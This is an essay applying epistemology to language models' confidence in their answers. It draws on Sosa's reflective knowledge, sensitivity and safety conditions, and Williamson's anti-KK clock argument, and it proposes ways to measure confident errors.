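Ernest Sosa makes the second-order requirement explicit. He treats a judgment as an attempt to get something right, like a shot at a target, and calls an attempt apt if it succeeds through competence. He calls an apt judgment animal knowledge. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, argues that reflective knowledge also requires a person to assess the risk of error competently. She must assess her skill at such questions, her current shape (whether she is alert and sober, for instance) and her situation, such as the light. If the risk is too high, she should suspend judgment. If she does judge, she must also know that the risk is low enough.

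Carter's *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing* discusses two of Sosa's examples. In one, a basketball player shoots from just inside the distance at which he is reliable, but he doesn't know where that distance ends and would have shot from beyond it too. His shot goes in through skill, but his choice to take it was poor. In the other, a patient at an eye exam thinks he is guessing at a line of tiny letters, but he gets every letter right year after year. Sosa credits him with a kind of animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge would require good reason to think he is reliable on that line, and therapy that simply made him more confident wouldn't provide it. Training a model simply to state higher confidence would be like that therapy.

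Carter objects that the patient lacks even animal knowledge because he doubts his own reliability. This dispute is about whether the patient knows the letters, and neither side thinks he knows that he knows them.

Sosa's assessment must come before the judgment, but it can come after work on the question has begun. In Kale's mathematics test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at judging its solutions than at predicting its success beforehand. A model that used the later assessment to decide whether to endorse a solution would still be choosing its shots.

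### Three possible requirements

A requirement of discrimination could mean any of the following:

- **High AUROC:** over all the questions, right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.
- **Sensitivity:** the model's confidence in this answer would have been lower if the answer had been wrong.
- **Safety:** confidence this high could not easily have accompanied a wrong answer.

Philosophers usually state the last two for outright beliefs. In the simple version in Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity*, someone who knows a proposition would not believe it if it were false. They trace the idea to Dretske, Goldman and Nozick.

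A model's confidence can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a model correctly answers "Lisbon" however we word the question, and would have answered differently only if its training text had been very different. Suppose it also states 0.99 confidence whatever it answers. Its confidence in "Lisbon" is safe for this question because the model could not easily have answered wrongly. But it is not sensitive, because the model would still have stated 0.99 if it had learned to answer "Porto".

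### Fifty certain answers

A high AUROC is not necessary. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It assigns 1.0 to 50 answers, all of them right, and 0.684 to the other 950, of which 650 are right. It is calibrated, because 650/950 is 0.684. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 50 × 300 = 15,000 of them, and the other 195,000 are ties:

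$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{15{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 195{,}000}{210{,}000} \approx 0.54$$

This AUROC is barely above chance, but the model may still know that it knows those 50 answers. Perhaps it assigns 1.0 only when it has an especially strong memory of the fact. A person can likewise know that she knows her children's birthdays while having no idea which of her guesses in a trivia quiz are right. The AUROC is low mostly because the model cannot distinguish the 650 right answers from its errors.

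No minimum AUROC above 0.5 would avoid the problem. If the model were certain of only one right answer and gave every other answer the same confidence, its AUROC would be about 0.5007. If it kept the 50 answers at 1.0 but assigned 0.6 to the other right answers and 0.7 to the wrong ones, its AUROC would be 0.07. It would then be very bad at judging most of its answers, but that doesn't seem to affect what it knows about the 50.

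Sosa's account explains what is still wrong with such a model. In Marshall's interview with him, *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa says the aim is to attempt something if and only if the attempt would be apt. Someone can fall short by trying when she isn't reliable enough or by holding back when she is. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would almost never miss, but her competence would be unimpressive. The model with 50 certain answers is similarly reliable within a narrow range.

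### Good rankings that are not enough

Predictor C, which ranks answers perfectly but assigns 0.99 to its errors, shows that a high AUROC is not sufficient either. If the model counts an answer as known whenever its confidence is at least 0.95, it will count all 100 answers as known, including the 30 that are wrong. In Goldman's terms, its percepts differ between right and wrong answers, but its beliefs don't. If it counted only answers at 1.00 as known, it would avoid every error. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the model uses its confidence.

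A predictor that only recognizes topics can also score very well. Suppose a model gets 490 of 500 geography questions right and 25 of 500 chemistry questions, and assigns a probability of 0.98 to every geography answer and 0.05 to every chemistry answer. It is calibrated and its AUROC is 0.97, but it gives its ten wrong geography answers the same probability as the 490 right ones, much as Henry would judge every barn to be real in a district where one in 50 is a facade.

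| Predictor | AUROC | Errors among answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 50 answers | 0.54 | 0 of 50 |
| Predictor C | 1.00 | 30 of 100 |
| Topics only | 0.97 | 10 of 500 |

The model with the lowest AUROC is the only one with no errors among its most confident answers. Measuring AUROC within each topic would expose the third predictor, but each score would still be an average over a whole topic. A model could have a low AUROC within geography and still be certain of a few answers for good reason.

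### Would the confidence have been lower?

Sensitivity concerns a single answer, so it avoids this problem. But a correct answer could have been wrong in two ways. The model might have written "Porto", or the capital of Portugal might have been Porto while the model still wrote "Lisbon". Only the first is possible in mathematics, because 17 × 23 could not have been anything but 391.

Researchers can test the first possibility by comparing a model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues found much weaker discrimination between these answers than between answers to different questions. If second-order knowledge requires sensitivity, most of the discrimination that researchers report in models is not the kind it requires.

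If a model never gets a question wrong, researchers could instead replace its answer with a wrong one and see whether P(True) falls. Under Goldman's restriction, the wrong answer should be one the model might confuse with the right one. If a model answers "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a better test than "Paris", since a drop in P(True) for "Paris" shows little when the model would never confuse it with Canberra.

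Sensitivity has well-known problems as a condition on knowledge, one of which is that it rules out some knowledge gained by induction. Someone who left ice cubes in a hot garden this morning knows by evening that they have melted. If they somehow hadn't, she would still believe that they had, so her belief isn't sensitive. A model that inferred from a long record of success that it was right about a capital would be in the same position.

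Another problem concerns second-order knowledge directly. Suppose I know that Omar has new shoes, and I also believe that I'm not mistaken about this. If I were mistaken, I would by definition still believe that he had new shoes, so I would still think I wasn't mistaken. The second belief can therefore never be sensitive, although it seems easy to know such things. In *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge*, Wallbridge (2016) replies that this objection leaves out the basis of the belief. Nozick had already said that we should hold fixed the method by which the belief was formed. In his example, a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows that he is, even though his parents would have told her the same if he were ill in bed.

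*Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge* (Becker) applies the sensitivity condition to a person's reasons instead of her beliefs. The condition then concerns whether her reason would still hold if the proposition were false, whatever she would then believe. The paper also reviews an earlier reply, which showed that a belief that one has a true belief can be sensitive. Oddly, a person could then know that she has a true belief but could not know the weaker claim that she does not have a false one.

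The objection is weaker for a model's answers than for a person's beliefs. A mistaken belief comes with some confidence by definition, but a model can write a wrong answer and give it a confidence of 0.2. Its confidence can therefore be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The objection still applies when a model is completely convinced of a wrong answer.

### Could the confidence easily have gone with an error?

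Under the safety principle, as stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone knows a proposition only if her belief is true in every case sufficiently similar to her own. Whether a model's confidence meets this condition depends on which cases count as similar.

If safety depends only on answers to the same question, it requires no discrimination. The capital-city model states 0.95 for everything, but if it always answers "Lisbon" for Portugal, it can never be confidently wrong on that question. This standard seems too lenient, because the model would also have stated 0.95 for a capital that it got wrong. The barn case suggests including other questions. Even if no one could have put up a facade where Henry's barn stands, he could easily have looked at a nearby facade instead.

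Once other capitals count as similar cases, those cases include the model's errors, and its confidence of 0.95 is no longer safe. It would be safe only if the model were less confident about the capitals it gets wrong. On this reading, a model needs discrimination only where it makes mistakes. A model that got every capital and every similar question right could be safe while stating the same confidence for all of them, just as Henry needs no skill at spotting facades in a district that has none.

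Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. In an example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, I drink a glass of pure water and believe it is pure. The person beside me has just won a lottery, and if she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in my glass. My belief could easily have been false, but I still seem to know the water is pure.

*Hoops and Barns* (2017) argues that Sosa asks too much if he requires the best kind of performance to be safe from failure. It proposes separating negligible risks from the rest. A similar allowance for models would mean that one error among thousands of very confident answers needn't count against all the others.

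### Knowing without being able to know that one knows

A more fundamental difficulty is that being right is not the same as knowing, so confidence could be a safe guide to which answers are right without being a safe guide to which ones the model knows. Timothy Williamson's argument against the KK principle shows how this can happen.

In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and no markings. Suppose the hand has 60 evenly spaced positions, and she can rule out only those more than two places from the true one. If the hand is at position 12, she knows it is from 10 to 14. If it were at 13, she wouldn't know this, because she couldn't rule out 15. But for all she can tell, it is at 13. She therefore knows that the hand is from 10 to 14 without knowing that she knows it. Looking harder wouldn't help if this is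 the limit of her eyesight, so the example also counts against the weaker principle that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it.

Of the five positions she can't rule out, 12 is the only one at which she would know that the hand is between 10 and 14. If all five are equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she knows this is 0.2. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) shows that in such models this probability can be as close to zero as one likes. He prefers this formal argument to Radford's example of Jean because some philosophers deny that Jean knows.

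The observer in the clock example can still have some second-order knowledge. When the hand is at 12, she also knows that it is between 8 and 16. She would still know this if the hand were anywhere from 10 to 14, so she knows that she knows it. Second-order knowledge requires a second margin for error on top of the first.

Suppose a model can say which region a town is in if the town has more than 10,000 inhabitants, but is always wrong about smaller towns. It cannot tell towns apart by size if their populations differ by less than 5,000. If knowledge requires being right in all the cases the model can't tell apart, it knows the answer only for towns of more than about 15,000 people, and knows that it knows only for towns of more than about 20,000. When the model is confident about a town of 17,000, it could not easily have been as confident in a wrong answer, but it could easily have been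 as confident in a right answer that it didn't know, such as its answer for a town of 13,000. Safety from error is therefore not enough for second-order knowledge, which requires safety from not knowing.

Defenders of the KK principle, including Das and Salow, have not accepted the argument. Williamson notes that critics can answer a simple model with a more complicated one in which the principle holds, but he replies that KK still fails in any model with the clock's symmetry and a few other natural features. *Are We Luminous* defends the safety conditions behind his wider argument, for degrees of confidence as well as outright beliefs. It argues that the only further assumption needed is the empirical one that certain dispositions structure our beliefs. Whether language models have similar dispositions is also an empirical question. If a language model's confidence changed only gradually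 as questions became harder, it would probably extend past the point where the model's knowledge ended. Williamson's argument would be weaker for a model whose confidence dropped exactly at that point.

### Evidence that favors without discriminating

Carter and Pritchard (2016), in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*, argue that people can know some things without being able to discriminate them from the alternatives. Zula, for example, sees a zebra at an ordinary zoo and knows that it is a zebra. She seems able to know, by deduction from this, that the animal isn't a mule cleverly disguised as a zebra, even though she couldn't tell the two apart by looking.

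This is another standard problem for sensitivity. If the animal were a disguised mule, Zula would still believe it wasn't one, so her belief is insensitive. Dretske concluded that people don't always know what they competently deduce from things they know, but many philosophers find this hard to accept.

Carter and Pritchard reply that Zula has favoring evidence. She knows that disguising a mule would be expensive and pointless, and that the zoo would probably be caught. This background evidence supports "zebra" over "disguised mule", even though the two would look the same to her. A zoologist who could spot a disguised mule at a glance would have discriminating evidence.

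They allow favoring evidence to do this only for possibilities that are remote from Zula's surroundings. If disguised mules might plausibly be at the zoo, she has to be able to tell them from zebras. If the possibility is remote but she has thought of it, or should have, favoring evidence is enough. Without favoring evidence, she loses her knowledge once she considers the possibility. A child who had never thought of disguised mules could know that the animal was a zebra, but might not know what to say if someone asked whether it was a disguised mule.

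Similarly, a model might dismiss the possibility that all its sources are wrong about Lisbon because thousands of independent texts are unlikely to share that mistake. It would not need to be able to detect the mistake. But the errors it actually makes are not remote possibilities. If it gets one capital in twenty wrong, evidence of its general accuracy cannot replace the ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Carter and Pritchard's distinction therefore limits the need for discrimination but does not remove it.

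They also discuss Jonathan Schaffer's example of a student who sees that a bird has black wings but doesn't realize that this marks it as a goldfinch and not a canary. The student has evidence that settles the question, but he doesn't know which bird it is. A model that never uses the information in its activations may be like this student.

### Measuring errors among the most confident answers

To test safety, researchers would choose a high confidence level, take the answers that reach it, and make small changes to the questions. They could reword them, reorder the options, or ask about a neighboring fact. They would then mark the new answers and compute:

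$$\text{confident error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that reach the confidence level}}{\text{all answers that reach the confidence level}}$$

An error made with low confidence would not count against the model, since its confidence would have fallen when it should. Some models would fail even on the original questions. In Xie and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen3 4B was often confidently wrong about trivia.

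Rewording a question can fail to expose a stable confusion. The model that mixes up Darwin and Lincoln would answer "1809" however the question about Darwin's birth year was worded. If researchers asked where Darwin was born, it might answer "Kentucky" with equal confidence.

Changes can also show whether a model's confidence depends on something that is only coincidentally linked to being right. In another of Goldman's examples, Sam has never been able to tell Judy from her twin, Trudy. After a bump on the head, he starts to identify someone as Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye, and by coincidence Judy develops one that same day. He can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubts that he knows which is which. A model whose confidence rose with the length of its answers would discriminate well, for a similarly poor reason, on a test where its right answers happened to be longer.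 Asking for shorter answers would reveal that its confidence depended on length.

Fifty correct answers are too few to establish a low error rate. If the true rate were 6%, a model would still get all 50 right about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 correct answers in a row. Asking 30 questions in ten versions each would not be an adequate substitute, because a model that gets one version of a question right will usually get the others right too.

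Williamson's second margin requires a wider test. Suppose researchers decide that a model knows an answer if it also correctly answers every question one small change away. To test whether the model is in a position to know that it knows, they would have to apply the same standard to each of those neighboring questions, which means checking questions two changes away. Some answers, such as those about towns of 17,000 people, would pass the narrower test but fail the wider one.
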